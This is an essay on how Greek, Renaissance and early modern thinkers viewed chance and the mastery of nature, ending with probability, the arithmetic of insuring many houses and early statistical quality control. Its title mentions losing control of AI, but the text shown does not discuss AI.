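# Technology, chance and the drive for control, from Bacon to fears of losing control of AI

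## Chance, skill and control in Greek thought

The contingency thesis is the claim that modern technology as a whole aims to remove contingency from human life. Something is contingent if it is neither necessary nor impossible, so that it could have been otherwise. For example, a harvest may or may not fail, and a child may or may not inherit a disease. On this view, dams, vaccines and weather forecasts belong to one effort, whatever their inventors had in mind. The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa holds a recent version. According to an essay in the magazine Comment, he thinks modern people try to master everything, "making the world calculable, manageable, predictable, and controllable in every respect". Someone who digs a well wants water, but according to the thesis, the well, together with everything else modern societies build, also serves a wish to leave nothing to luck. Writers who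 hold the thesis usually tell it as a history in which the Greeks accepted limits that Machiavelli, Bacon and Descartes refused. The same history now appears in arguments about losing control of advanced AI.

Greek writers often contrasted *techne* with *tuche*. *Techne* is a teachable art or skill based on knowledge of causes, such as medicine or building. *Tuche*, in Latin *fortuna*, is chance as it affects human success and failure. For the history of technology and control, the main question is how far these writers expected techne to overcome tuche.

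### What chance is

In *Physics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle begins his discussion of chance with a dispute over whether it exists. In one example, a man goes to the market and meets someone he wanted to see but did not expect to find there. Those who deny chance argue that the meeting has a definite cause, the man's wish to shop, so there is no need to explain it by chance. Others think that chance is a real cause, but a divine one that human intelligence cannot understand.

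Aristotle accepts neither view. Some things, he observes, happen always and others for the most part, and nobody ascribes either to chance: frequent rain in winter is normal, frequent rain in summer is not. Chance belongs to what remains, and within that remainder to results that somebody might have pursued as a goal but in fact did not. His example is a man collecting subscriptions for a feast, who goes to some place for another reason and gets his money there. Had he known, he would have gone for the money. (Readers usually fuse this case with the market meeting into one story, about a man who goes to market and happens to run into his debtor.)

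Aristotle calls this an incidental cause. A builder is the cause of a house because he is a builder. If he also plays the flute, a flute-player caused the house, but only incidentally. In the same way, the man's errand brought him his money, though any number of other errands would have done as well, such as following somebody, avoiding somebody or going to see a show. So Aristotle can accept the premise, held by those who deny chance, that every chance event has causes. He rejects their conclusion that nothing happens by chance, because none of those causes is directed at the result or regularly produces it.

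Aristotle keeps the word "chance" for beings that can deliberate and uses "spontaneity" for the wider class, which includes cases such as a tripod that falls and happens to land on its feet, so that it can serve as a seat. Modern usage mostly ignores the distinction. In the broad sense, chance covers events that no one intended and that are not the regular result of their causes. Fortune is a narrower term. Aristotle notes that people speak of good or ill fortune when the result is of some size, and that they are right to think it unstable, because chance events do not happen reliably.

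The example of the debtor also helps distinguish chance from three related ideas. Suppose a lender who normally shops on Saturdays goes out for bread on a Tuesday, meets a man who owes him forty euros, and comes home with the money.

- The meeting was *contingent*, since he could have stayed at home. A meeting by appointment would have been contingent too, because appointments fall through, but it would not have been chance.
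- It was *chance* because neither man went out for it and their habits do not normally bring them together.
- *Ignorance* is a fact about the lender, who did not know that the debtor buys his bread on Tuesdays. A neighbour who knew this, and saw the lender set out, could have predicted the meeting, and the lender would still have got his money by chance. Ignorance can also exist where nothing is open any more: the notes in the debtor's wallet are either genuine or forged, whether or not the lender can tell.
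- *Risk* came in earlier, when he made the loan. He exposed himself to a possible loss whose likelihood he could try to estimate and charge interest for. Part of that risk was that the debtor would simply refuse to pay, which would be a decision and no accident.

A remedy for one of these may not affect the others. Better information cures ignorance, and interest compensates for risk, but the debtor can still default. Removing the contingency itself would require a debtor who could not fail to pay. According to the contingency thesis, modern technology involves this kind of demand. The demand goes well beyond control in the ordinary sense, which is the ability to set attainable goals and reach them reliably despite disturbances.

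### Techne against fortune

The Greeks argued about luck most openly in medicine. In the treatise *On the Art*, printed in the collection *Hippocratic Writings* as "The Science of Medicine", an unknown physician replies to critics who said that patients recover through good luck. He does not exclude luck, but he notices that patients who get good care tend to have good luck and those who get bad care tend to have bad luck. People who recover without seeing a doctor, he says, must have stumbled on the treatment a doctor would have ordered, such as fasting, bathing or resting. He argues that where a procedure can be right or wrong, there is something to know, and therefore an art. Finally, he goes much further and claims that every phenomenon turns out on examination to have a cause, so chance is no more than "an empty name".

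Aristotle rejects the argument in that last step, which also fits poorly with the modest opening. On his account, a sick man who hits on the right diet without knowing that it is right has recovered by chance, however dependably the diet works. The physician in *Hippocratic Writings* also credits medicine with the recoveries but blames the deaths on disobedient patients or the power of the disease, and he never compares treated patients with similar untreated ones. The treatise is almost worthless as evidence that Greek medicine worked, but it is much better evidence that a Greek professional thought a techne should replace luck with knowledge of causes.

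In *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew on texts of this kind to attribute four features to techne: universality, teachability, precision and a concern with explanation. The medical treatises show three of these features and lack the fourth.

Universality means that the expert deals with kinds of case. The good physician in *Hippocratic Writings* compares a patient's symptoms with similar cases he has seen and remembers how those were cured. He can therefore look ahead, while the patient cannot, because he knows only his own illness. Expertise, unlike luck, can also be taught, since what holds for a kind of case can be passed from one person to another. The treatise insists that anyone with education and intelligence can become an expert. Concern with explanation means that the expert can say why a treatment works. The author thinks this is nearly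 all that matters, because in his view knowing what causes a disease and how to prevent it amounts to being able to cure it.

Precision was the sore point. Hippocrates, in *On ancient medicine*, concedes that it is hard always to hit on the best course because "there is no such accuracy in the Art", although many cases call for it. (The attribution to Hippocrates is traditional; scholars do not know who wrote this treatise either.)

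Plato wanted more than that. In a passage of the *Philebus* quoted in *Early Modern Philosophy of Technology* (Arnăutu, 2013), Socrates says that without counting, measuring and weighing, the crafts would be left with only conjecture, routine and lucky guesses. Plato's boldest proposal applies measurement to the conduct of life. In the *Protagoras* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates argues that if our lives depended on choosing correctly between odd and even, or between larger and smaller quantities at different distances, knowledge of number and measurement would save us. He reasons that our lives do depend on choosing correctly between pleasures and pains, which also differ in size and distance, so an art of measurement would save us here too. On this view, a person who seems "overcome by pleasure" has measured badly.

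The argument for an art of measurement depends on a premise that the speakers in the dialogue accept without much resistance, that the pleasant is good and the painful bad. If that is true, goods differ only in amount and a single scale can rank them. But if friendship and health differ in kind, the art has nothing to measure. Readers still disagree about whether Socrates believes the premise or adopts it only for the argument. The art would reduce the role of luck in uninformed choices by keeping people from overrating a pleasure because it is near, but it would not prevent accidents such as shipwrecks. Plato also leaves the idea undeveloped. Socrates puts off saying what sort of art this is, and the conversation ends with the speakers confused about whether virtue can be taught.

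Aristotle takes a different view in his best-known remark on the subject. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (VI.4), he quotes the tragic poet Agathon's line that art loves chance and chance loves art. His reason is that both concern things that can be or not be, rather than things that are necessary. A builder can put up a wall because the stones could be arranged differently, and the wall may fall for the same reason. Yet Aristotle also says in the *Politics*, in a line that Arnăutu cites, that the occupations most truly arts are those with the least element of chance. I don't think these remarks need to conflict, because a craft can work on things that could be otherwise and still be better the less it relies on luck.

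The doctors were so defensive because they always faced the question of whether a patient would have got better anyway, whereas nobody suspected a builder of being merely lucky. In a passage of the *Metaphysics* that Arnăutu also quotes, Aristotle asks why health sometimes comes about without any art while a house never does. He answers that some materials can set themselves moving in the required way, as a body does when it heals unaided, while others, such as stones, cannot.

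### Why this was not a programme of total control

Aristotle writes that art partly completes what nature cannot finish and partly imitates it. He adds that if houses grew naturally, they would form by the same steps a builder follows. His favourite comparison for nature is a doctor who treats himself, because nature also works towards an end from within. On this view, the craftsman's ends are already given. A physician decides how to restore health but not what health is, and he has no reason to want a differently designed body.

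Arnăutu also takes the passage as a rule, one that forbids craftsmen to invent forms for which nature offers no precedent. This seems too strong a reading of the sentence. Aristotle mentions the crafts, which everyone agrees have purposes, to argue that nature has purposes too, not to instruct builders. According to Arnăutu, medieval Aristotelians did read it as a rule, which may explain much of its later influence. Even on the weaker reading, Aristotle is still far from Bacon, who wanted knowledge that could transform nature.

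Aristotle also thought that art has a limited effect on things, because the craftsman's form stays on the surface while the material keeps its own principle of change. In an example that Arnăutu takes from the *Physics*, if someone planted a wooden bed and anything sprouted, it would be wood and not a bed.

Aristotle also ranked knowledge of what cannot be otherwise at the top and techne, which deals with what can be otherwise, near the bottom. Arnăutu describes the social side of this attitude, noting that Plato's *Laws* bars citizens from the crafts and prescribes marks of disgrace for any who take one up. Arnăutu also notes that both philosophers looked down on work done merely for use, though Aristotle's school made an exception for farming because it trained good soldiers. A thinker who believes that the best life consists in contemplating necessary truths has little motive to abolish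 contingency, because he can turn his attention away from it.

The physicians did not share this disdain for useful work, but they also set limits on their art. The defender of medicine in *Hippocratic Writings* defines the art as relieving the sick and refusing to treat patients whom disease has already overcome. Fire is his strongest caustic, so he considers a disease incurable if it needs a caustic and does not yield to fire. He thinks a man who demands more is closer to madness than to ignorance.

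### Evidence against too neat a contrast

Other Greek texts sound much less restrained. *Places in Man*, another Hippocratic treatise, declares in a passage quoted by Today in Science History that all of medicine is already established and that its principles "clearly have very little need of good luck". Even the cautious text in *Hippocratic Writings* describes internal diseases as mastered only as far as possible *for the present*, and expects more from future investigators. When a body shows no useful signs, it describes provoking them by having the patient run or walk uphill, or by giving acid draughts to bring up phlegm. The limits it accepts are partly those of the available instruments, which can improve.

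Mechanics is harder still to fit into the picture of art as nature's assistant. The *Mechanical Problems*, a treatise handed down among Aristotle's works but probably written by a follower, opens with the poet Antiphon's line that by art we master the things that defeat us by nature. Its standard example is the lever, which lets a small force move a great weight. Greek craftsmen also built automatic puppets, and Aristotle compared their workings with the movements of animals. As Arnăutu explains, he held that the puppets only pass on motion that someone has put into them, so they did not change his view of nature. The people who built them may have thought differently about their work. Most of what survives on the standing of the crafts comes from philosophers who did not practise them, so it is a poor guide to what Greek engineers hoped for.

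The myth of Prometheus expresses both pride in human skill and doubt about its power. In *Prometheus Bound*, the tragedy traditionally ascribed to Aeschylus, Prometheus claims to have given mortals all their arts, from number and writing to ships and medicine, but then admits that art is far weaker than necessity. Protagoras tells another version in Plato's *Protagoras* (Lamb, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1924). Prometheus finds human beings naked and unarmed and steals fire and craft knowledge for them. They can then make houses, clothes and food, but wild beasts still kill them, and when they gather in cities they wrong one another and continue to die. Zeus has to send them respect and right, and he orders Hermes to give these to everyone, although a few experts are enough for the arts.

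In Plato's text, Protagoras then distinguishes fortune from what people can learn. He says that nobody scolds a man for being ugly or puny, and that people only pity him, because such things come by nature or fortune. They keep their anger and punishment for faults that practice and teaching could have corrected. If he is right, any skill that brings a misfortune under human control also gives people someone to blame for it.

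## Bacon and Descartes on mastering nature

Greek physicians had to argue about luck because patients sometimes recover without treatment. Niccolò Machiavelli, a Florentine official whom the Medici had dismissed, had to argue about it because Italian governments kept falling. Chapter 25 of Machiavelli's *The Prince*, which he wrote around 1513, begins with the opinion that fortune and God govern the world so completely that effort is useless. He confesses that recent upheavals sometimes tempt him to agree. But he wants to leave room for free will, so he supposes that fortune decides half of what people do and leaves them the other half, or a little less. He offers no evidence for the figure. (Frederick the Great, according to a note in one English edition, put the share of "King Chance" at three quarters.)

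Machiavelli then compares fortune to a river. In flood it carries off trees, buildings and soil, and nobody can stand against it. In fair weather people can build dikes and banks, so that the next flood runs off through a canal or at least does less damage. He compares Italy to open country without these defences. He thinks the foreign invasion would have changed less, or would not have come at all, if Italy had prepared as Germany, Spain and France had.

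A dike does not affect the rain, and its builders cannot predict when the flood will come. They control only how much harm it does. The remark that the invasion might never have come implies that defences can also prevent the event itself. That is more true of armies than of rivers, because an invader can see a wall and decide not to attack.

The rest of the chapter is less hopeful. Two rulers may be equally cautious and only one succeed, because success depends on whether a ruler's temperament suits the times. Pope Julius II attacked Bologna while the other powers were still hesitating, and won. He always acted this way, and would have been ruined if he had lived to face circumstances that called for caution. Someone who could change his conduct with the times would keep his good fortune, but Machiavelli thinks hardly anyone can, since people find it hard to go against their nature or give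 up a method that has always worked. So a ruler's own character limits his control, however well he prepares.

Machiavelli nevertheless concludes that boldness is better than caution because, he says, fortune is a woman and yields to young men who beat her. This does not follow from what he has just said about Julius, and it fits poorly with his comparison of fortune to a river, since building dikes in dry weather takes caution. The political philosopher Leo Strauss later saw Machiavelli as starting a modern attempt to conquer chance. The river comparison by itself supports the smaller claim that preparation helps.

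### Commanding nature by obeying it

Francis Bacon, Lord Chancellor of England, wanted power over nature. His *Novum Organum* (1620) is a book of numbered aphorisms that he offered as a replacement for Aristotle's logic. He states the core of his programme in the third aphorism, where he writes that human knowledge and human power meet because people cannot produce an effect if they do not know its cause, and that "Nature to be commanded must be obeyed". A cause identified in theory becomes a rule to follow in practice. For example, someone who knows that damp makes iron rust can prevent rust by keeping the iron dry.

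Read literally, the aphorism conflicts with Bacon's view that people discovered gunpowder by accident. He presumably means that nobody can produce an effect at will, or count on it, without knowing its cause. Aristotle thought something similar about the sick man who happens on the right diet.

Bacon also uses the word "obeyed" in a precise sense. In the fourth aphorism he says that people can only bring natural bodies together or move them apart, and that nature does the rest from within. A brewer, for example, can combine barley, water and yeast, but cannot do the fermenting himself. Human power over nature therefore always depends on regularities that people did not choose and cannot suspend.

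A Greek physician might have agreed with Bacon so far, but they differ over the limits of an art. The physician who defended medicine in *Hippocratic Writings* called a disease incurable once it had resisted his strongest remedy. Bacon objects to this sort of reasoning in aphorism 88. He says practitioners blame nature for the weakness of their art and declare impossible whatever they cannot do, which makes them judges in their own case. He mentions two doctrines that have the same effect. The first is that the sun's heat differs in kind from the heat of fire, and the second is that only nature can truly mix substances, while human beings merely put them side by side. If either were true, craftsmen would know in advance that they could not make certain natural products. Bacon thinks philosophers held such views partly to make their own knowledge look complete.

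Bacon also differs from the Greeks on the purpose of the sciences, though less than aphorism 81 suggests. There he says their true goal is to give human life new discoveries and powers. But he still values the contemplation of truth. He writes that works matter more as pledges of truth than for the comforts they bring, and, near the end of the first book, that contemplating things as they are is worthier than all the fruits of invention.

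The programme covers human beings as well. Bacon expects his method to apply to anger, fear, memory and politics as much as to heat and light. He wants to control even the investigator, and asks in the preface that the mind be guided at every step, as if a machine were doing the work.

### Accident in discovery

Bacon thought chance also governed how people made inventions. He says in aphorism 8 that the works already known come from chance and experiment, since the existing sciences only arrange what people have already found. In aphorism 82 he compares the usual approach to groping in the dark in the hope of hitting on the right way, when it would be better to wait for daylight or light a candle first. So Bacon wanted to remove chance both from the effects people get from nature and from the way they learn to get them.

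In aphorism 108, Bacon notes that people have made many useful discoveries by accident, while busy with something else. He argues that they should make far more, and at shorter intervals, if they search on purpose and in an orderly way. He grants that people sometimes stumble on what a careful search had missed, but he thinks the opposite happens more often.

In the next aphorism, Bacon considers how people would have responded to descriptions of gunpowder, silk and the compass before these were known. If they had heard of a device that could knock down towers from a distance, they would have imagined bigger catapults, and hardly anyone would have thought of a sudden fiery blast. They would have assumed that a thread finer and stronger than linen came from a plant or soft animal hair, and laughed at anyone who mentioned a worm. They would have pictured an instrument that shows the points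 of the compass as elaborate astronomical equipment, never a piece of magnetic stone or metal. Bacon infers that nature still held many useful secrets unlike anything then known.

But if nobody could have imagined gunpowder in advance, it is hard to see how anybody could have looked for it. Bacon answers that investigators should start from observations rather than from the product. They should work from these to general principles about causes, and then from the principles to new works, some of which they could not have thought of at the start. In the second book he tries the first step, from observations to principles, on heat. He lists hot things, such as sunlight and flame, then similar things that lack heat, such as moonlight, then things whose heat varies. He rejects every account of the nature of heat that doesn't fit the lists, and is left with the view that heat is a kind of motion.

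Bacon also separates experiments "of fruit", which aim at a useful result, from experiments "of light", which aim only to find a cause. He claims that experiments of light never fail, because they settle the question whichever way they turn out. An alchemist who tries to make gold depends on luck, while someone who heats the same metals to learn what heat does to them gets an answer whatever happens, at least if the experiment is well designed.

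When Bacon states his claim about accident carefully, it is modest. He says the hidden inventions would come to light by themselves over many ages, but the method would bring them sooner and together. Three centuries of organised research have borne out much of this, though accidents still lead to discoveries. Alexander Fleming found penicillin in 1928 because a mould had contaminated one of his dishes. Bacon's comparison also ignores how many people, over many centuries, could have made accidental discoveries. Yet he attributes his own part in the new method to good luck more than to ability, since he thinks chance affects people's thoughts as well as their deeds.

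### Salomon's House

Bacon imagined the method at work in *New Atlantis*, a tale published after his death in 1626. European sailors come upon Bensalem, an unknown island in the Pacific. One of the fathers of Salomon's House, a research college there, tells their spokesman that the college seeks to know the causes of things and to extend human power to "the effecting of all things possible". The long list of its equipment in the Francis Bacon Research Trust's edition (2026) includes furnaces, orchards that fruit out of season, chambers with healing air, submarines and "some degrees of flying in the air".

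Thirty-six fellows divide the research among them.

| Office | Fellows | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants of Light | 12 | Travel abroad under other nationalities and bring back books and experiments |
| Depredators | 3 | Collect experiments from books |
| Mystery-men | 3 | Collect experiments from the crafts and liberal sciences |
| Pioneers or Miners | 3 | Try new experiments of their own choosing |
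| Compilers | 3 | Arrange the results in tables |
| Dowry-men or Benefactors | 3 | Look for practical uses and for the causes behind the results |
| Lamps | 3 | Direct more penetrating experiments, after a general consultation |
| Inoculators | 3 | Carry out those experiments |
| Interpreters of Nature | 3 | Draw general principles from the discoveries |

Only the three Pioneers try whatever experiments they think good. Everyone else gathers what is known or works on material that colleagues have passed along, so hunches have a small, defined role.

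Two of the college's achievements answer the doctrines that Bacon had complained of in the *Novum Organum*. Its furnaces imitate the heat of the sun, and its medicines blend their ingredients almost as completely as natural substances do. The father also says that the fellows breed new kinds of serpents, worms, flies and fishes out of rotting matter, and that they do not do this "by chance", because they know beforehand which mixture will produce which creature. Most people in Bacon's time believed that such animals arose by themselves from decay, so the fellows were turning a spontaneous event into a planned one. But flies and fishes do not come from rotting matter, so the fellows claim to foresee something that does not happen.

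The college keeps secrets. Its fellows consult on which discoveries to publish, and take an oath to conceal the rest. They reveal some of these to the State and withhold others. At the same time they forbid one another, on pain of disgrace and fines, to make any natural effect look more miraculous than it is, although they run a house of illusions and could deceive people easily. (The tale still attracts political readings, among them one by the investor Peter Thiel and Sam Wolfe.)

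William Rawley, Bacon's chaplain, who published the tale, wrote that Bacon had also meant to describe the best laws for a commonwealth. According to the Francis Bacon Research Trust, Bacon left this undone because he thought it more important to assemble examples for his natural history. The volume did include the *Magnalia Naturae*, a list of wonders, especially those useful to humans. It begins with prolonging life, slowing aging, curing diseases that physicians consider incurable, and easing pain. Later entries include changing people's height and features, strengthening intellects, creating new species, raising storms, and making instruments of destruction "as of war and poison". The list gives no explanations or methods.

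### Descartes and the phrase "as it were"

Descartes stated a similar hope more briefly in *Discourse on the Method* (1637), which he published with works on optics, geometry and meteorology as samples of what his method could do. In the sixth part, he proposes replacing the speculative philosophy of the schools with a practical one. If people understood fire, water, air, the stars and other bodies as distinctly as they understand the trades of craftsmen, they could put these things to every suitable use and so make themselves "as it were, masters and possessors of nature".

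Writers who quote the line often leave out "as it were", which translates the French word *comme*. Descartes may have meant that God already owns nature and human beings can only act in God's place, or that their mastery would be approximate. The sentence does not make clear which he meant, but on either reading he does not say that people will own or fully command nature.

Descartes (1596–1650) wants to use power over nature to invent endless devices that would let people enjoy the fruits of the earth without labour. He thinks it more important to use that power to preserve health, which he considers the first good in this life and the basis of all the others. Because the mind depends heavily on the state of the body, he thinks that if anything can make people wiser, it is probably medicine. He believes that with enough knowledge of causes and remedies, people might escape countless illnesses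 of body and mind, and perhaps even the weakness of old age. He names two obstacles to this research, the shortness of life and the lack of experiments.

One English translation of Descartes's *Discourse on Method* uses "masters" consistently so that readers can connect the passage on mastering nature with the opening of the second part. There Descartes argues that a work by a single master is usually better than one that many hands have pieced together. His example is an old town whose streets are so crooked that one would think chance had laid them out, not people using their reason. He prefers the regular town that one engineer designs on an empty plain. He complains about chance more directly here than in the passage on mastery, and his complaint concerns buildings and beliefs, which people make themselves.

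Descartes gives nearly the opposite advice about fortune. The third maxim of his provisional morality, in the third part, is to try to conquer himself rather than fortune, and to change his desires rather than the order of the world. His reasoning, which could have come from a Stoic, is that only our thoughts are wholly in our power, so once we have done our best, whatever we still fail to get is impossible as far as we are concerned. He calls the whole code provisional, so he may have meant the maxim to lapse as science advanced, but he never says so. The two pieces of advice are also compatible, since someone can look for a cure while preparing to live without one.

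### Did Bacon license the torture of nature?

Enlightenment writers made Bacon a hero of reason. In the twentieth century, according to The New York Review of Books, Martin Heidegger and the critical theorists of the Frankfurt School turned him into a villain who had confused science with technology. In *The Death of Nature* (1980), the American historian Carolyn Merchant argued that the science of Bacon's century helped to bring about the domination of nature and the devaluation of women, and that Bacon's rhetoric had made control of nature respectable.

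Much of the case against Bacon rests on his metaphors. Landau (1998), in *Feminist Criticisms of Metaphors in Bacon's Philosophy of Science*, quotes Merchant's claim that witch trials influenced Bacon's philosophy and style, and the philosopher Sandra Harding's claim that he used metaphors of rape to recommend experiment. In a passage that critics often cite, Bacon tells King James that one need only "hound nature in her wanderings" to be able to lead her back to the same place later. He adds that a seeker after truth should not hesitate to enter "holes and corners". He is discussing whether a natural history should include reports of sorcery, so the holes and corners are most naturally read as disreputable subjects, though the image is still intrusive.

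Pesic replied in *Wrestling With Proteus* that a close study of Bacon's works contradicts the claim that he advocated torture. Proteus was a sea god who changed shape to escape questions and answered only if someone held on to him. Bacon took him as a figure of matter, which shows what it can do when an investigator applies force to it. Pesic reads this as a heroic struggle between the investigator and nature, in which the "vexation" of nature tests and purifies both. *Vexation* can mean anything from annoyance to torment, but Bacon's own comparison supports a milder sense. He says that a man's disposition never shows fully until somebody crosses him, and that nature too reveals more under the "trials and vexations of art". How nature is purified is less clear, since in the *Novum Organum* the investigator's mind is what needs cleaning.

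Mathews points out in *Is Bacon to blame for the evils of our polluted age?* that the most famous phrase in the dispute, about putting nature on the rack, appears in none of Bacon's works. It comes from Leibniz, who used it later in the century to praise the art of experiment that Bacon had begun.

Looking back on her book after twenty-five years, Merchant accepted that Bacon did not use terms such as "the torture of nature", but maintained that his followers read his rhetoric that way, with some justification. Leibniz's remark gives her some support, because he admired Bacon and described his method in exactly those words. But Pesic (2008), in *Proteus Rebound*, denied that the writings of Bacon's successors show them continuing a programme of abuse. He also objected that Merchant still traced the experimental method to "human torture transferred onto nature", and that her emphasis on witch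 trials ignored Bacon's view that much of witchcraft was superstitious or imaginary.

In the same year, the literary scholar Brian Vickers, an editor of Bacon's works, published a long article arguing that feminist accounts of Bacon misread his language. The historian Katharine Park, one of his targets, replied in *Response to Brian Vickers* (2008) that he had misread her, taking two or three sentences from a long article on another topic and crediting her with positions she had argued against. Merchant's *Secrets of Nature* (2008) shifts the argument from torture to secrecy. Merchant says that older constraints on entering nature's inner recesses gave way to an assumption that nature would willingly reveal her secrets.

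That version is easier to support from Bacon's text. In the *Novum Organum*, he invites readers past the outer courts of nature into "her inner chambers" and refers to secrets still lying in nature's womb. In the preface, he also writes of overcoming "nature in action". The language is both sexual and military in places, though it is never as brutal as Machiavelli's advice about fortune. The quarrel over metaphors has also drawn attention away from a literal case. The fellows of Salomon's House test poisons on live animals, and keep some alive after removing organs that Europeans consider vital, to learn what might be done to the human body.

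Other readers emphasize Bacon's motives. *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon*, an essay sympathetic to him, proposes that his utilitarianism "might better be called his charity", since he cared about bread, cloth and medicine as things people needed. It adds that Bacon took the miracles of Jesus, which fed and healed people, as models of compassion and wanted science to do the same. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Bacon* likewise describes his lifelong project as knowledge for the "use and benefit of men".

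Montuschi, in *Order of man, order of nature*, traces the idea of dominion over nature to Genesis and treats it as the guiding principle of Bacon's science. Bacon himself writes that humanity should recover a right over nature that God had bequeathed to it. (The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg looked for the origins of the modern programme in late medieval theology.)

Bacon wanted power over nature for charitable ends, but those ends still require a great deal of it, since curing every disease would take extensive control over bodies. He relies mainly on the character of those in charge to restrain that power. In aphorism 129 he says that discoveries bring benefits without harm or sorrow to anyone, though a few lines later he names gunpowder among the three inventions that have changed the world. He answers the objection that people may misuse the arts by saying that they may also misuse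 wit, courage and wealth, and that "sound reason and true religion" will govern the new powers. The members of Salomon's House take an oath and pray that God will turn their discoveries to good uses, but nobody outside the college checks what they do.

### How much control they promised

The *Magnalia Naturae*, a list of wonders published posthumously, is the strongest evidence that Bacon's ambition was unlimited, but he had ridiculed several of the same items as empty promises in aphorism 87 of the *Novum Organum* (1620). There he mocks the "talkers and dreamers" who have loaded mankind with promises of prolonging life, slowing ageing, easing pain, exalting the intellect and altering the air.

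Bacon is less inconsistent than he looks. He shares many of the aims of the people who make such promises, but he objects that they announce results without any way of getting them. He compares their promises to the exploits of Amadis of Gaul, a hero of romance, and true arts to those of Julius Caesar, who did greater things than Amadis does in the stories, and did them by real means. In aphorism 117 Bacon declines to promise any particular works himself, and he admits that the natural history he has collected is neither large nor accurate enough for his method.

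Bacon's argument for starting anyway resembles a bet. In aphorism 114 he says that people who don't try throw away the chance of an immense good, while those who try and fail lose only a little labour. He would not need this argument if he were sure of success. But he could also be wildly optimistic. He writes that if someone could tell investigators the facts of nature in each case, they would need only a few years to discover all causes and sciences.

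These texts partly support the contingency thesis. Both men wanted power over illness and ageing, and Bacon also hoped for power over weather, living species and the human passions, far more than any Greek physician had sought. But neither man said that this power would eliminate chance. Bacon ends the second book of the *Novum Organum* by saying that the arts and sciences can repair "in some part" the dominion that humanity lost in the Fall. The aim of Salomon's House is to effect all things *possible*, and Rawley warned in his preface that the model was too vast to imitate in every respect, though most of it lay within human power.

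Even on Bensalem, the fellows control nature only in part. They can make snow, hail and rain inside large buildings and have engines for strengthening winds, but the island still has plagues, swarms of harmful creatures, storms, floods and earthquakes. The fellows travel from city to city to forecast these and advise people on what to do about them.

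## Calculating with chance instead of removing it

The fellows of Salomon's House could not prevent earthquakes, so they tried to forecast them. Within thirty years of Bacon's death, mathematicians began to calculate what to expect over many chance events, without forecasting any single one.

In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about how two gamblers should divide the stakes if they stop before either has won. In one of Pascal's examples, each player has put in 32 gold coins, the first to win three rounds takes everything, and they stop when one player leads by two rounds to one. If the leader won the next round, he would get all 64 coins. If he lost, the players would be level and each could fairly take back 32. So 32 coins belong to the leader in any case, and he has an even chance of winning the other 32. Pascal gives him half of those, for a total of 48, without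 needing to know who would have won the next round.

Deaths and crimes also turned out to follow regular patterns. In 1662 John Graunt, a London shopkeeper, used the city's lists of deaths to estimate that 36 of every 100 children died before they were six. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley worked out from the records of Breslau what people of different ages should pay for an annuity, an income for life. In the 1830s Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer, noticed that the number of people accused of crimes in France hardly changed from year to year, although each crime was somebody's decision.

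Ancient writers mainly saw chance as something nobody could calculate. *Twenty Years After* (Zabell, 2011) quotes Caesar's remark that in war chance often causes great reversals by slightly tilting the balance. That may be true of a single battle, but over thousands of births or thefts, small accidents push in both directions and largely cancel out if they are independent.

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking made this change the subject of *The Taming of Chance* (1990). In its opening chapter, *The argument*, he writes that the Age of Reason had dismissed chance as a superstition of the vulgar. In the nineteenth century, officials began to count people and their habits, and a new kind of law about people appeared, expressed in probabilities. It became possible to think that the world might be regular without obeying universal laws of nature. In a passage quoted in Understanding Society's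 *Ian Hacking on chance as worldview* (2013), he says that people accepted chance because "it brought order out of chaos".

People could use the new methods without believing that anything really happens by chance. The French mathematician Laplace held that all events, even those that seem too insignificant, follow from the great laws of the universe (Hacking, 1983). For him, probability measured human ignorance. According to the Holberg Prize's *About Ian Hacking*, Hacking thinks the concept has from the beginning concerned both degrees of belief and how often things happen. An insurer can ignore whether each fire was inevitable, because the frequency of fires is the same either way.

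Some physicians disdained averages. The French physiologist Claude Bernard wanted to banish chance from his science, according to Towards Data Science's *The Empire of Chance*. He mocked a colleague who had collected urine at a railway station to analyse the average urine of Europeans. Bernard had a point, since an average may not describe any actual patient, but it can still be what someone paying for thousands of patients needs.

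### Insuring ten thousand houses

Suppose 10,000 households each own a house worth 100,000, and each house has a 1% chance of burning down in any year. The expected loss per house is 1% of 100,000, or 1,000 a year, but each household loses either nothing or 100,000. The standard deviation of the loss per house, which measures how far results typically lie from the expected value, is 100,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 9,950.

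If the fires are independent, the standard deviation of the average loss shrinks with the square root of the number of houses. With 10,000 houses, it falls by a factor of 100, from 9,950 to about 100. The insurer expects 100 fires a year and will rarely see fewer than 70 or more than 130. If it charges each household 1,300, its premiums will fall short of claims in roughly two years out of a thousand.

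The households have exchanged a small chance of ruin for a certain, moderate cost. The insurer has not made any house less likely to burn, and it doesn't know which ones will. Its payout replaces only what money can buy, so a family that loses its photographs in a fire still suffers a misfortune that its neighbours escape.

All this depends on independence. If ρ is the correlation between any two houses' losses, σ the standard deviation for one house and *n* the number of houses, then

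variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

The second term in the brackets shrinks as the pool grows, but the first does not. With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation of the average is about 3,150 for 10,000 houses and still about 3,150 for a million.

Even a correlation of 0.1 between losses can bankrupt an insurer. This could happen on a coast where most years bring no damage, but once in eleven years on average a storm destroys 11% of the houses. Each house still has a 1% yearly risk, and the correlation between any two is almost exactly 0.1. When the storm comes, the insurer owes 110 million, while premiums of 1,300 per house bring in 13 million a year. The accumulated premiums will cover the losses if the storm comes in the eleventh year, but the insurer will be bankrupt if it comes in the second.

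Insurers can spread the risk by covering houses on several coasts or by paying other companies to take over part of it. This helps if storms in different places are independent, but it cannot protect against a disaster that strikes everywhere at once. Insurance therefore controls total losses only when their causes are mostly local. Insurers also need to know the 1% figure, which they estimate from past fires and which becomes misleading if building materials or the climate change.

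### When correction makes things worse

Manufacturers had to learn when to leave chance alone. Around 1920 the Western Electric Company, which made telephone equipment for the Bell System, discovered that repeatedly adjusting a process to correct departures from its average could make the output more variable. But a large departure might mean that something had broken. The company gave the physicist Walter Shewhart the problem of telling the two situations apart, according to the statistician Churchill Eisenhart's entry *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography (2008).

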